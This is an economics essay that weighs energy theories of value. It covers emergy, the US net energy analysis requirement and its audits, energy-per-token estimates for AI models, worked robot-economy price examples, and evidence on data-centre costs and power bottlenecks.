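The American ecologist Howard Odum (1924-2002) dealt with most of these questions by counting all the available energy that nature and people have used up, directly and indirectly, to make something. He called this measure emergy. Its unit is the solar emjoule because Odum traced everything back to sunlight, converting tides and the earth's internal heat into equivalent amounts of sunlight.

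Plants capture only a little of the sunlight that reaches them, very little plant matter turns into coal, and a power station loses more than half of the coal's heat. In Odum's tables, a joule of coal therefore stands for roughly 40,000 solar emjoules, and a joule of electricity for roughly 170,000. These factors are meant to reflect differences in quality, so emergy doesn't treat heat and electricity as equal. It also includes labour, rain and soil. Odum didn't divide energy between joint products, so wool and meat each carry the emergy of all the grass the sheep ate, and the analyst must not add them together.

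Emergy analysts judge a fuel or power source by dividing the emergy it delivers by the emergy of the goods and services bought to obtain it. Mary Odum, a health-policy specialist, explains in *Energy, ecology, and economics revisited* (Resilience, 2013) that energy sources tend to look worse by this measure than by others because it includes more of the inputs.

Critics of emergy point out that its conversion factors are uncertain, particularly for coal and oil, because nobody can measure how much sunlight went into a swamp 300 million years ago. Economists object that the method ignores what people want. It can also give different values to identical things. Coal formed from plants that captured sunlight poorly has more emergy than chemically identical coal from another seam, even though both burn equally well and a buyer has no reason to care about the difference.

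Odum's followers reply that emergy is meant to measure everything that went into a product, including rain and soil, whereas a market price reflects only what a buyer is willing to pay. They also think it is worse to leave inputs out than to estimate them roughly. Mary Odum argues that corn ethanol and other marginal fuels look productive only because cheap fossil fuels subsidise them in ways the usual accounts miss.

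These are fair points about environmental accounting, where nature's unpaid work is easy to overlook. But emergy isn't a good basis for prices, because the amount of past sunlight behind a thing is a poor measure of what people give up by using it today. Mary Odum also cites a calculation that emergy per dollar of world output has fallen by about a third since 1970. She reads this as a loss of value, but the ratio would also fall if the economy had learned to make more from the same resources.

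### Net energy analysis in American law

The United States once required its officials to use energy accounts. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, Congress worried about paying for new fuels that took more energy to produce than they delivered. The Federal Nonnuclear Energy Research and Development Act, which became law on 31 December 1974, stated that a technology's potential to produce net energy at the commercial stage "shall be analyzed and considered in evaluating proposals". Net energy is a source's output minus the energy spent on finding, extracting, converting and delivering it. A new agency, the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), was responsible for carrying out this requirement.

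Two and a half years later the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that ERDA had made little use of the method (Canfield, 1977, *Net Energy Analysis*). ERDA's planning office had budgeted $672,000 for studies. The national energy plan mentioned two completed studies, but the auditors found no sign that they had influenced it. The fossil fuel office did use net energy routinely and said it continued only processes with a positive yield. The solar division had some results but didn't trust them. The fusion programme couldn't yet describe a working plant well enough to analyse one.

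ERDA officials said that the results were unreliable, and the auditors found plenty of evidence for this. Some analysts stopped at the energy needed to get fuel to the point of distribution, while others included workers' journeys and even the building of new towns. Data on the energy in concrete or mining machines were old or missing. The auditors compared two studies that had used different methods and boundaries:

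| Technology | Energy delivered per unit spent, study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Oil shale | 25.6 | Negative net yield |
| Geothermal power | 7.7 | 57.0 |
| Nuclear fission | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Solar electricity | 4.2 | Negative net yield |

Neither study's figures are consistently higher than the other's, so correcting one by a constant factor wouldn't reconcile them. Oil shale looks much better than geothermal power in study A and far worse in study B. Congress had told the agency to consider a number but hadn't said what to include in it.

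Supporters of the method told the auditors that energy units, unlike dollars, aren't affected by inflation and can reveal problems that don't show up in prices. One analysis had found that the net energy yield of American crude oil had fallen to a tenth of its original level over 40 years, while oil prices stayed fairly steady. Opponents replied that a dollar cost reflects more considerations than an energy cost. Even the supporters wanted net energy only as a supplement to other tests. Canfield pointed out that imported oil looked extremely attractive on a net energy basis, though the embargo had just shown its disadvantages.

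After the Department of Energy took over ERDA's work, GAO's *DOE Funds New Energy Technologies Without Estimating Potential Net Energy Yields* (1982) found that the department still wasn't doing the analysis as the law required and that its objections didn't hold up. GAO warned that the government might support a technology because it looked profitable even though its energy yield was poor. It recommended comparable cost estimates, uniform data on proposed plants and a database of indirect energy use. The department disagreed with all three and carried out none. Congress might have insisted, but GAO later recorded that congressional interest in new energy technology had subsided after large budget cuts.

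The agencies had a real excuse in 1977, since a method that produces opposite results for oil shale can't be used to decide whether to fund it. The excuse was weaker by 1982, because the auditors had asked for common rules and better data. But common rules would have made the studies comparable without showing that the chosen boundary was right.

### The energy in a million model tokens

If AI did most of an economy's work, its price list would have to include AI output. Language models read and write text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word, and companies usually charge per million tokens. The simplest way to estimate the energy used per token is to divide a server's power by the number of tokens it writes each second. A server that draws 4 kW and writes 2,000 tokens a second uses 2 joules per token, or about 0.56 kWh per million. Outsiders can't read the meters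 in a company's data centre, so *Token Arena* (2026) uses a more elaborate formula of this kind, with an allowance for cooling.

Published figures differ widely. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) estimates 0.37 joules per token written, or about 104 watt-hours (Wh) per million tokens, for a model with 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). *Position* (2026) gathers measurements for models of about 65 billion parameters on Nvidia's H100 chips. They range from 1.1 to 3.5 joules per token, or about 310 to 970 Wh per million, depending on how the operator runs the model. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published estimates, includes one analyst's figure of 1,950 Wh per million tokens written.

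Processing input and generating output also take different amounts of energy. The analyst in Bahi's database estimates 390 Wh for a million tokens of new input, a fifth of the figure for output, and 39 Wh for a million tokens that the system has already processed and stored. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* estimates that input takes slightly more energy than output. Its estimate counts mainly arithmetic, but a chip generating text spends much of its time and energy fetching the model's parameters from memory.

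Energy per token also depends on the model's size and the number of other users. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) found that going from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters in one family of models raised energy per token 7.3 times. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) shows that energy per token falls as a chip handles more requests together. The energy attributed to one person's answer therefore depends partly on how many other people are using the server at the same moment, which is another case of the joint-product problem.

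The best evidence on boundaries comes from Google's measurements of its own data centres. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that a median text prompt to the Gemini assistant in May 2025 used 0.10 Wh if they counted only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres. Across all data centres, the chips used 0.14 Wh. Ordinary processors and memory added 0.06 Wh, idle machines 0.02 Wh, and cooling and power conversion another 0.02 Wh, for a total of 0.24 Wh.

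The table below starts from the lowest measured figure in *Position*, about 300 Wh per million tokens, and scales it up in Google's proportions. It is only an illustration. It assumes that the 300 Wh covers the AI chips alone, although the measurements in *Position* don't all count the same parts of the system, and Google's models and chips are different ones:

| What the account includes | Wh per million tokens written |
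|---|---|
| AI chips only | 300 |
| Plus ordinary processors and memory | 430 |
| Plus cooling and power conversion | 470 |
| Plus idle machines | 510 |
| Plus making the hardware | about 560 |
| Plus training, if the model writes 1,000 trillion tokens | about 610 |
| Plus training, if the model writes 100 trillion tokens | about 1,060 |

Idle machines add little to Google's energy use per answer because Google keeps its machines busy. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) describes an H100 server that draws 5.6 kW when working and about 2.5 kW when idle. If it works 30% of the time, it uses about twice as much electricity per answer as it would if it worked constantly. Yet of the 132 energy estimates in Bahi's database, only one fully accounts for idle capacity, and none includes the energy used to make the hardware.

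The hardware line in the table is a rough conversion, because Elsworth and colleagues count chip manufacture only as carbon emissions. Together with some smaller sources, these emissions come to about 0.01 grams per prompt. If they all came from electricity that emits 500 grams per kWh, roughly the average for Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, manufacturing would add 0.02 Wh per prompt, or about 8%.

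Widening the boundary to include construction, mining and supply chains could add much more. In *The Global Energy and Emissions Footprint of AI Diffusion*, Kolasi includes them and estimates that AI accounts for up to 1.1% of world energy demand in 2026, compared with 0.2% in an estimate that covers only electricity. Only part of the gap comes from the added inputs, because Kolasi also counts self-driving cars and industrial robots as AI. He calls the result a first approximation.

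Training energy is the hardest to assign. Kolasi quotes a figure of 50 million kWh for training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. That adds 500 Wh per million tokens if the model produces 100 trillion tokens in its lifetime, but only 50 Wh if it produces ten times as many. The company can't know the total until it retires the model, and by then it has sold all the tokens. Companies also use large models to teach smaller ones, as Elsworth and colleagues say Google does. Some of the energy that trained the large model therefore belongs to the small one's output, but no meter can measure how much.

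Any tag would also soon be out of date. Elsworth and colleagues found that the energy used by Google's median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. Most of the fall came from improvements to the models, so the product had changed along with its energy use. Energy use also depends on the length of the answer. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) estimated a median of 0.31 Wh for an ordinary query to a very large model and 3.91 Wh when the model writes 15 times as much, as it may when it reasons at length before answering. A fixed energy price per answer would therefore be badly wrong for many answers, and a price per token would need frequent revision.

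## When prices would follow energy content, and whether they do

Even a perfect record of the energy embodied in every good would not show that prices are proportional to it. Competition would make them proportional if energy were the only non-produced input (the only one the economy cannot make more of), each industry made a single product at a unit cost that didn't depend on output, and the interest rate were zero.

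### An economy of robots and meals

Suppose robots do all the work in an economy that makes only robots and meals. Building a robot takes 100 kWh of electricity and wears out a fifth of another robot. Cooking a meal takes 5 kWh and wears out a tenth of a robot. (That is absurdly heavy wear for one meal, but it keeps the numbers simple.) If people state prices in kWh, and R and M are the prices of a robot and a meal, then costs equal prices when:

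R = 100 + 0.2R

M = 5 + 0.1R

The price equations are the embodied-energy equations with prices in place of energy contents, so they have the same solution. A robot costs 125 kWh and a meal costs 17.5 kWh. Competition keeps prices at these levels. If meals sold for 20 kWh, a new kitchen could buy the inputs for each meal for 17.5 kWh and undercut the others. At 15 kWh, kitchens would lose money and close.

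People's tastes don't affect these prices. With 17,500 kWh a day, the economy can produce 1,000 meals, or 140 robots beyond those needed to replace worn-out ones, or any mix in between. Making one fewer robot always frees enough electricity for about 7.1 more meals. If everyone becomes hungrier, the economy makes more meals and fewer robots, and the price of a meal stays the same.

Paul Samuelson published the general result in 1951. Economists call it the non-substitution theorem because a change in demand never makes firms substitute one production method for another. Firms may know many ways to make a good, but the cheapest is the same whatever mix of goods people want. At zero interest, the cheapest method also has the least embodied energy.

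Now suppose that kitchens and robot factories have to buy their robots in advance, and that whoever puts up the money expects 50% on it. (At 5% a year, interest comes to about that much over eight years.) The equations become:

R = 100 + 1.5 × 0.2R

M = 5 + 1.5 × 0.1R

A robot now costs about 142.9 kWh and a meal about 26.4 kWh. The price of a meal has risen by half and that of a robot by only a seventh, because robots made up 71% of the cost of a meal but only 20% of the cost of another robot. If the shares had been equal, interest would have raised both prices in the same proportion, and relative prices would still have matched energy content. Similarly, a twelve-year-old whisky takes little more energy to make than new spirit, but it sells for more because the distiller has waited twelve years for the money.

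Scarcity of another input has a similar effect. If interest is zero again, but each robot contains a chip in limited supply, for which buyers pay 50 kWh more than the energy it took to make, the robot equation becomes R = 100 + 50 + 0.2R. The price of a robot is then 187.5 kWh, and the price of a meal is 23.75 kWh.

| | Price of a robot (kWh) | Price of a meal (kWh) | Meals per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
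| Energy is the only scarce input, no interest | 125 | 17.5 | 7.1 |
| 50% interest on robot inputs | 142.9 | 26.4 | 5.4 |
| Scarce chip worth 50 kWh, no interest | 187.5 | 23.75 | 7.9 |

A robot has an energy content of 125 kWh in every row and a meal has 17.5 kWh, so an accountant who measured energy perfectly would see no difference between these economies.

Prices like these can also lead firms to use more energy. Suppose kitchens have a second recipe that takes 12 kWh and wears out only a twentieth of a robot. It embodies 18.25 kWh, so no kitchen would use it when energy is the only scarce input and interest is zero. At 50% interest, however, it costs about 22.7 kWh against 26.4 for the old recipe, and with the scarce chip it costs 21.4 against 23.75. Kitchens would switch in both cases, and they would be right to if chips really were scarce. The economist Schefold pointed out in *Energy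 and Economic Theory* (1977) that even perfect competition minimises money costs, not energy use.

### The same condition as a planner would see it

The result doesn't depend on markets. A planner maximizing output can work out each scarce input's shadow price, the extra output that one more unit of the input would allow.

Suppose people want only meals, and the economy has 17,500 kWh a day, enough to make a thousand. Making a meal wears out a tenth of a robot, but each meal requires an eighth of a new one because building robots also wears out robots. A thousand meals therefore require 125 new robots, and so 125 chips. If 200 chips arrive each day, 75 are left over, and an extra chip would add no meals. An extra kWh would add about 0.057 of a meal. Energy is then the binding input, meaning the one that limits output, and planners who valued goods by their energy content would value them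 correctly.

With only 100 chips a day, production stops at 800 meals and 3,500 kWh goes unused. An extra kWh is worth nothing, while an extra chip would allow eight more meals. The right prices therefore follow chip content, so a robot, which takes 1.25 chips in all, is worth ten meals instead of 7.1. People could still keep accounts in kWh for convenience, but their figures would overstate the cost of meals relative to robots.

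When more than one input is scarce, the shadow price of a good is a sum:

price = energy content × shadow price of energy + chip content × shadow price of chips

Valuing a chip at 50 kWh gives 125 + 1.25 × 50 = 187.5 for a robot, as in the table. Land, ore or skilled people would each add another term. Prices are proportional to energy content when all the other terms are zero. (They are also proportional if every good happens to use the scarce inputs in the same ratio, but there is no reason to expect that.)

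The calculation also shows when demand can affect prices. With 130 chips a day, the economy can use up both its chips and electricity by making 900 meals and 14 extra robots, and the equations no longer fix the price of a chip. If people are keen on robots, which use more chips per kWh than meals do, they bid up the price of chips. The price of a robot can then settle anywhere between 7.1 and 10 meals, depending on demand, so it can't be determined by measuring the production process alone.

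### Demand, matter and the choice of yardstick

In an economy that met the condition exactly, demand would decide how many meals people ate but not their price. Critics often object that energy theories ignore what people want, but that objection would have little force in such an economy. It applies when a second input is scarce, or when one process makes several products, even if only one input is scarce. For example, if keeping a sheep takes 300 kWh, competition ensures that the wool and meat together sell for 300 kWh, but the price of each depends on how much buyers want wool and how much they want meat.

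Schefold gave a practical case from electricity supply. Some homes used electric heating at night, although the power station turned only about 40% of the energy in its gas into electricity and the householder could have burned the gas directly. Electricity companies made this attractive by charging night customers little more than the running costs and recovering the cost of the power stations from daytime customers. A kWh took about as much gas to produce at midnight as at noon, but sold for less because fewer people wanted it.

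Another objection is that energy is not the only thing nature supplies in limited amounts. In *Energy Analysis and Economic Valuation*, Georgescu-Roegen (1979), who had proved a version of the non-substitution theorem independently of Samuelson, attacked the "energetic" dogma that only energy matters. "Matter matters, too", he argued, because it also degrades with use. Tyres leave rubber on the road and coins wear thin, and nobody can gather up all the particles. Rich ore is therefore a scarce input in its own right, and in the robot economy it would take the place of the chip.

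The usual answer is that energy can make up for poor ore. Schefold, though no admirer of the energy school, wrote that with sufficient energy, materials and labour people could recover almost any material from the ocean. Suppose someone finds a way to make an equally good chip for 10 kWh, in any quantity. Nobody will then pay 50 for the old one. A robot will cost 137.5 kWh and a meal 18.75, and these prices again equal the energy embodied in them. Scarce materials therefore stop affecting prices once people can produce a substitute for each of them from energy alone. This answer is coherent, but it depends on technology that mostly doesn't exist. Schefold himself doubted that anyone would be able to recycle the lead scattered from car exhausts for a very long time. Until a substitute arrives, the owners of good ore can charge more than the energy used to produce it, perhaps for decades.

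Energy theorists also face an objection first raised about labour. Schefold noted that they add up direct and indirect energy much as followers of the labour theory of value add up hours of work. He called the school "energocracy", after the physiocrats, the eighteenth-century French economists who traced all wealth to the land. He warned that the resulting figures are weights the analyst assigns after deciding that the energy content of an industry's products should equal that of its inputs, and do not follow from the conservation of energy.

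Karl Marx claimed that profit exists because workers put in more hours than it takes to produce the goods their wages buy. In the early 1980s the American economist John Roemer showed that the same argument can be made with any basic commodity in place of labour, meaning any commodity that every industry needs directly or indirectly. In the two-industry economy of steel and trucks, a truck takes two tonnes of steel, and making a tonne of steel wears out a hundredth of a truck, so making a tonne of steel uses up 0.02 tonnes of steel. Profit is possible only if that figure is below one, and an analyst could use the same method to give every good a steel value.

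Roemer's result undercuts a popular argument for measuring value in energy, that an economy survives only if its energy industries deliver more energy than they use. Podolinsky's requirement that work return ten times the energy put into it was an early version. The requirement is real, but every basic commodity has to meet a similar one, so it's no reason to choose energy over steel. However, Roemer's result concerns the existence of profit and doesn't show that steel values would predict relative prices as well as energy values do. Energy also differs from steel in that people can only capture and convert it, not make it.

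Ecological economists, who study economies as parts of the natural world, rest much of their case on that difference. In *Toward a sustainable and desirable future*, Costanza gives six reasons for treating available energy as the one primary input. Some of them overlap, since they all say that every good contains energy and nothing happens without it. He adds that fuels can replace one another but nothing can replace the ability to do work. His most interesting reason concerns the planet as a whole, which gains and loses almost no matter but receives sunlight continuously. On that scale, he argues, labour, land and capital are all intermediate products, since each needs the others and all of them need energy.

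But an input can be indispensable without being scarce. Air is free, even though everyone needs the oxygen in it. The sunlight reaching the earth's surface carries thousands of times as much energy as people buy and sell, so the energy entering from outside the planet isn't in short supply. The argument about the whole planet also relies on a timescale too long to matter for prices. Sunlight and the earth's heat may have helped to concentrate copper into ore over millions of years, but the buyer of a copper mine can't wait that long for more ore.

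The ecological economists are more convincing when they criticise other theories. Christensen (1989) complains that modern economics neglects the physical principles governing the use of materials and energy. This is fair, since textbook models often let capital replace fuel without accounting for the energy that machines need. Correcting this would add energy and materials to the theory of production, but it wouldn't make energy the only cost. Judson, in *The Convergence of Neo-Ricardian and Embodied Energy Theories of Value and Price*, proposes combining the energy equations with those of the neo-Ricardians, who follow Piero Sraffa in deriving prices from methods of production. That seems a sensible place to look for common ground, but Sraffa's equations include a rate of profit, and as the robot economy shows, a positive rate is enough to make prices diverge from energy content.

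### What American industries showed

Prices could still be roughly proportional to energy content in practice if interest were low and other scarce inputs added similar amounts to most prices. In *Embodied Energy and Economic Valuation* (1980), Costanza compared the energy embodied in the output of American industries with the dollar value of that output. He found a strong relationship, with R² (the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight line based on the other accounts for) between 0.85 and 0.98. The relationship appeared only when he included sunlight and the energy used to support workers and government. He found almost no correlation with direct energy use alone, or with embodied energy without those additions.

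The editors of *Science* first rejected the paper without sending it to reviewers, then changed their minds after Costanza and the economist Herman Daly wrote to them. Few people liked the result. According to Costanza, Howard Odum thought money left out so much of nature's work that the correlation couldn't possibly exist. Economists thought the calculation had to be wrong because a single commodity couldn't explain the value of everything. Daly also disputed the paper's interpretation for years.

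The economist David Huettner accused Costanza of double counting, because workers' food and heating are normally part of an economy's final product and Costanza had also counted them as inputs to labour. The charge fails if the analyst consistently counts household purchases only as inputs. The steel-and-truck economy with households then has 800 tonnes of steel and 70 trucks left over. At 6 MWh a tonne and 30 MWh a truck, these embody 6,900 MWh, exactly the fuel the economy burned. But this method gives an odd picture of the economy, in which people eat in order to work and the final product is mostly investment.

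Robert Herendeen argued that the correlation could be an artefact of the method. Wages are typically 30 to 50% of an industry's costs, so treating households as an industry that sells labour gives every other industry a large input from the same supplier. This should pull all the energy intensities (energy per dollar of output) towards a common value. To settle the question, Herendeen and Costanza worked together on a 1984 study of 87 sectors.

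Costanza and Herendeen compared each sector's dollar output with the energy embodied in its inputs. They left out sunlight this time, and recorded fuel either where it entered the economy, at the mine or well, or where someone burned it. These are their values of R² for 1972:

| Sectors compared | Energy recorded where it enters the economy | Energy recorded where someone burns it |
|---|---|---|
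| All 87 | 0.805 | 0.978 |
| Without the five energy sectors | 0.986 | 0.978 |
| Without households and government | 0.247 | 0.851 |
| Without the energy sectors, households or government | 0.876 | 0.851 |

The results for 1963 and 1967 are very similar, so the 1972 result wasn't a fluke. But the fit in the left-hand column depends heavily on which sectors are included. Including the energy sectors spoils the fit, because a dollar spent on coal or crude oil buys far more energy than a dollar spent on other goods. In 1967 a dollar's worth of coal embodied more than 40 times as much energy as a dollar's worth of shoes.

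Costanza and Herendeen justify treating the energy sectors separately by comparing them with transport. Statisticians count only the service a railway provides in moving goods, because otherwise almost everything the country made would appear as an input to railways. Similarly, an oil company could be said to sell the service of bringing energy from nature to its customers. This treatment is reasonable for tracing where fuel ends up, but less helpful for replacing dollars with kilowatt-hours, because fuels are the goods whose prices match their energy content least well.

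### The dispute over circularity

To test whether the correlation was an artefact, Costanza and Herendeen replaced the real pattern of labour inputs with invented ones. They used the 1967 data, recorded energy at the point where it was burned, and excluded households and government from the comparison. The real pattern had raised R² from 0.39 to 0.87. Giving every industry labour in the same proportion to its total inputs raised R² only to 0.46. Labour in proportion to value added (an industry's sales minus what it buys from other industries) raised it to 0.83. A "mirror image" pattern, which gave the least labour to the industries that really used the most, lowered it to 0.01.

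So adding a large input from households doesn't by itself produce a high correlation, and Costanza and Herendeen were right on that narrow point. The figure of 0.46 is the best evidence, because a uniform labour share should have made the results more alike if Herendeen's original suspicion had been correct. The mirror-image pattern is less persuasive because no economy looks like that. The other two invented patterns were at least somewhat realistic, and both raised the correlation.

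They also found that the criticism held in a small four-sector example where fuel entered through only one sector. Every labour pattern they tried there made the energy intensities more alike. The left-hand column of the table is close to that case, because fuel enters through only five of the 87 sectors. They ran the full-scale tests only with fuel recorded in the sector that burned it, so the tests are a weaker defence of the 0.986 than of the 0.851.

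A condition that Herendeen had proved in 1981 explains where the correlation comes from. Once labour and government count as purchased inputs, the only part of an industry's revenue that doesn't pay for inputs is property income, which is mainly profits, interest and rent. Each industry then has two balances:

cost of inputs + property income = sales

energy embodied in inputs + fuel burned = energy embodied in output

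If every industry burns the same amount of fuel per dollar of property income, the second line is the first multiplied by a constant, and embodied energy is exactly proportional to sales. If the ratio varies between industries, embodied energy is no longer proportional to sales. Costanza and Herendeen attribute their result to the relatively high correlation they report between property income and fuel burned in the American data.

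The correlation between energy content and prices is real, but it isn't clear that energy determines value. Industries with a lot of machinery and buildings tend to burn a lot of fuel, and their owners expect a return on that capital. We would therefore expect the same correlation if prices reflected wages and the cost of capital.

### What sector totals do to a correlation

A simpler statistical problem affects all these figures. The regressions compare each sector's total dollar output with its total embodied energy, and both totals are large for large sectors. Take three imaginary industries with sales of $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion, which embody 50,000, 150,000 and 80,000 Btu per dollar. A dollar spent in the middle industry buys three times as much energy as one spent in the smallest, so prices don't follow energy content. Yet the R² between total sales and total energy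 is 0.99, mostly because the third industry is so much larger than the others.

The sectors in the American data differ in size far more than these three, with outputs and energy inputs that each span more than four orders of magnitude. In 1972 pipelines had an output of $1.6 billion and households, as the study defines them, had an output of $1,283 billion. Adding households and government, the two largest sectors, to a comparison that already included the energy sectors raised R² from 0.247 to 0.805 but brought neither coal nor oil closer to the line. Costanza and Herendeen knew that households and government could have too much influence on the fit, so they gave results with and without them. Even without them, the regression includes sectors as different in size as retail trade and pipelines.

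Energy intensities avoid the problem, because dividing by output removes the effect of size. If prices followed energy content, every sector would have the same intensity. These are some of the 1972 figures, with energy recorded where it enters the economy:

| Sector | Energy embodied per dollar of output (Btu) |
|---|---|
| Real estate | 32,600 |
| Communications | 43,200 |
| Wholesale and retail trade | 77,400 |
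| Railways | 109,900 |
| Air transport | 167,500 |

Air transport took slightly more than five times as much energy per dollar as real estate. If the United States had switched to energy prices in 1972, a flight that had cost the same as a month's rent would have cost about five months' rent. In 1967 the range outside the energy sectors was wider, from about 36,700 Btu per dollar for government enterprises to 424,500 for paving materials. Real estate is at the low end because much of what a tenant pays for is location, which, as in the robot economy, is scarce but takes no energy to make.

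Across the non-energy sectors in 1972, the standard deviation of energy intensities was 61% of their average. Many manufactured goods have fairly similar intensities, so embodied energy would be a tolerable guide to the relative prices of goods such as furniture and farm machinery, but a bad one for housing and travel, which matter more to most household budgets.

The study also can't show whether the relationship holds for individual products. It claims only that embodied energy is a good static correlate of value for large aggregates, and compares this relationship to the gas laws, which describe large numbers of molecules rather than single ones. But the gas laws have a stronger theoretical basis, because physicists can derive them from the behaviour of molecules. Nobody has derived a proportionality between price and energy from the behaviour of buyers and sellers, except under the restrictive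 condition at the start of this section.

### Later evidence

All three years in the study came before the oil embargo of 1973. Within a few months of the embargo, the price of crude oil roughly quadrupled, while the energy in a barrel stayed the same and the work of pumping it hardly changed. Other prices rose much less. An energy theory of value does not explain this jump. It can be explained by supply and demand and by the market power of the exporting countries, which Schefold thought was limited mainly by the cost of substitutes such as liquefied coal.

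In 1997 the computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell, who study the labour theory of value, took up Roemer's point that any basic commodity could serve as a measure of value. Using British input-output tables for 1984, they calculated the labour, electricity, oil, and iron and steel embodied in each industry's output. Labour content matched prices more closely than any of the others. This is a problem for anyone who treats a high correlation between energy content and prices as proof of an energy theory of value, because the same kind of evidence supports the labour theory better.

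Correlations between sector totals may not support either a labour theory or an energy theory of prices. In 2002 the economist Andrew Kliman examined the correlation between labour values and prices across American industries from 1977 to 1997, and found that it almost disappeared once he divided by costs to allow for differences in industry size. Cockshott and Cottrell disputed this correction. Dividing by costs can remove a real relationship along with a false one, so the argument isn't completely settled. But the same criticism applies to correlations between sector totals offered as evidence for an energy theory.

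The economist Benjamin Leiva accepts that the proportionality exists and has tried to explain it. In *Why are prices proportional to embodied energies?*, he argues that conventional economics can't account for it. This overstates the puzzle, because conventional theory predicts exact proportionality when energy is the only scarce input, and the correlation across sectors can arise without any energy theory. His model starts from the idea that production rearranges matter, which people can do only by transferring energy. A person living alone has a limited amount of energy to use, so the real cost of a good is the extra energy transfer needed to obtain one more unit of it. In an economy with trade, he argues, money prices come to represent these costs. *Energy's place in economic theory* (Leiva 2019) adds a study of food prices in several countries, which he presents as further evidence.

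Leiva denies that this amounts to an energy theory of value. His measure of cost includes the scarcity of the machines and workers that transfer the energy, and it depends on consumers' preferences and on uncertainty. A cost defined so broadly may well match prices, but metering energy use would not be enough to measure it. In the robot economy, it would have to include the 50 kWh that buyers pay for a scarce chip, and the only way to find that number is to see what they are willing to pay.

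Costanza's interpretation has also become more modest. He now thinks "energy cost" is a more accurate term than "energy value", and he regards input-output tables as records of cost too, which leave out much of what contributes to human well-being. On this view, his correlation is between two measures of cost. He still considers embodied energy a good indicator of total cost, including environmental damage that market prices omit. That claim is harder to test than the original one, because a gap between a good's price and its energy content could now mean either that the theory is wrong or that the price omits some of the good's cost.

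## Whether energy is the binding input of an AI economy

People who expect an AI economy to use energy as its unit of account often start from the claim that energy is the constraint on AI. They may mean that electricity makes up most of the cost of running AI, that a shortage of power limits how fast companies can add computing capacity, or that energy will be the only scarce input left once machines can build chips, robots and power stations by themselves. People often use evidence for one of these claims to support another, but one can be true when another is false. For example, a cheap input can still limit production. In 2021 American carmakers parked thousands of nearly finished trucks while they waited for chips that cost very little compared with a truck.

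### What an AI data centre spends its money on

Most of the money goes on chips. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs about $8.2 billion to build. To compare this with an electricity bill, an accountant has to turn it into a yearly cost. The research group Epoch AI charges 24% of the price of servers and 13% of the price of buildings for each year of use, which covers both wear and the return that investors expect. It also assumes that the machines run at 71% of full power on average and that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kWh. With those assumptions, the yearly costs of Van Nieuwerburgh's campus are roughly:

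| | Cost to build | Cost per year | Share of yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networks | $5.6 billion | $1.34 billion | 75% |
| Buildings and cooling | $2.2 billion | $0.29 billion | 16% |
| Power infrastructure | $0.4 billion | $0.05 billion | 3% |
| Electricity | | $0.10 billion | 6% |

The table leaves out staff, maintenance, land and taxes. Epoch AI includes them in its model of a larger site, which costs $8.5 billion a year. The model's inputs imply an electricity bill of about $590 million, or 7% of that total. The share depends on how long the chips last. If they last only three years, the yearly total rises to about $13 billion and electricity's share falls to 4.5%. If they last seven years, the share is 8.4%.

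A rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips costs about $4 million and uses about $90,000 worth of electricity a year, including cooling. That $4 million would buy enough electricity to run the rack for about 45 years. Making the rack takes much less energy than that, so a price based on its embodied energy would be far too low.

The electricity bill may understate the cost of power. *Power grids can't keep pace with AI data center boom* (Huang, 2026) reports a complaint from the industry's suppliers that most cost models count the electricity a site uses but not the power stations and lines behind it. The complaint only partly applies to Epoch AI's model, because an industrial customer's bill normally covers existing power stations and lines, though new ones may cost more. Even so, electricity would have to cost about $1.12 per kWh, more than 13 times Epoch AI's figure, to make up half of the total cost.

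Operators can therefore absorb large increases in energy prices. In April 2026, during the war in Iran, Epoch AI's *AI energy use* assessed that even a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for oil and gas tankers, probably wouldn't seriously disrupt the growth of compute, though it could slow data centre construction. Ostrovsky (2026) argues in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that companies willing to pay for chips will probably be able to pay for power too.

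### What is holding up new data centres

Getting power delivered is harder than paying for it. The International Energy Agency's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists six supply bottlenecks. Four concern electricity: gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines. The other two are memory chips and advanced packaging, the step in which manufacturers join processors to memory.

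*The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's account of the report, gives waiting times of five years for a gas turbine, two to three for a transformer and one to two for high-end memory. A longer wait doesn't necessarily mean a tighter constraint, since a developer who ordered turbines years ago may now be waiting for memory. The IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

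Share prices give some indication of whether investors expect energy itself to be scarce, or only the equipment that delivers it. The IEA found no sign that AI had raised energy companies' share prices in general since the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, because AI's demand is too small compared with the whole energy sector. The companies whose valuations had become more closely linked to AI were makers of gas turbines and electrical equipment, some nuclear companies and some energy start-ups. If investors had expected AI to make energy scarce everywhere, ordinary energy producers should have gained too.

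The totals support the same reading. The IEA projects that the world's data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kWh) in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity, up from 485 in 2025. Air conditioning matters more to total energy demand. Cooling accounts for more than 40% of the growth in world energy demand to 2035 in all three scenarios of the IEA's November 2026 *World Energy Outlook*, according to 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), a Chinese news report.

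But these projections assume that the bottlenecks persist. The IEA's central forecast has hardly changed since 2025, despite booming investment, because the agency expects shortages to hold back construction. Its figure for 2030 is equivalent to an average power draw of 108 gigawatts (GW) for all the world's data centres combined. Ostrovsky instead extends the recent trend and arrives at 100 GW for American AI data centres alone by the end of the decade. The two figures are hard to reconcile, and much of the gap probably comes from disagreement about how quickly suppliers can expand.

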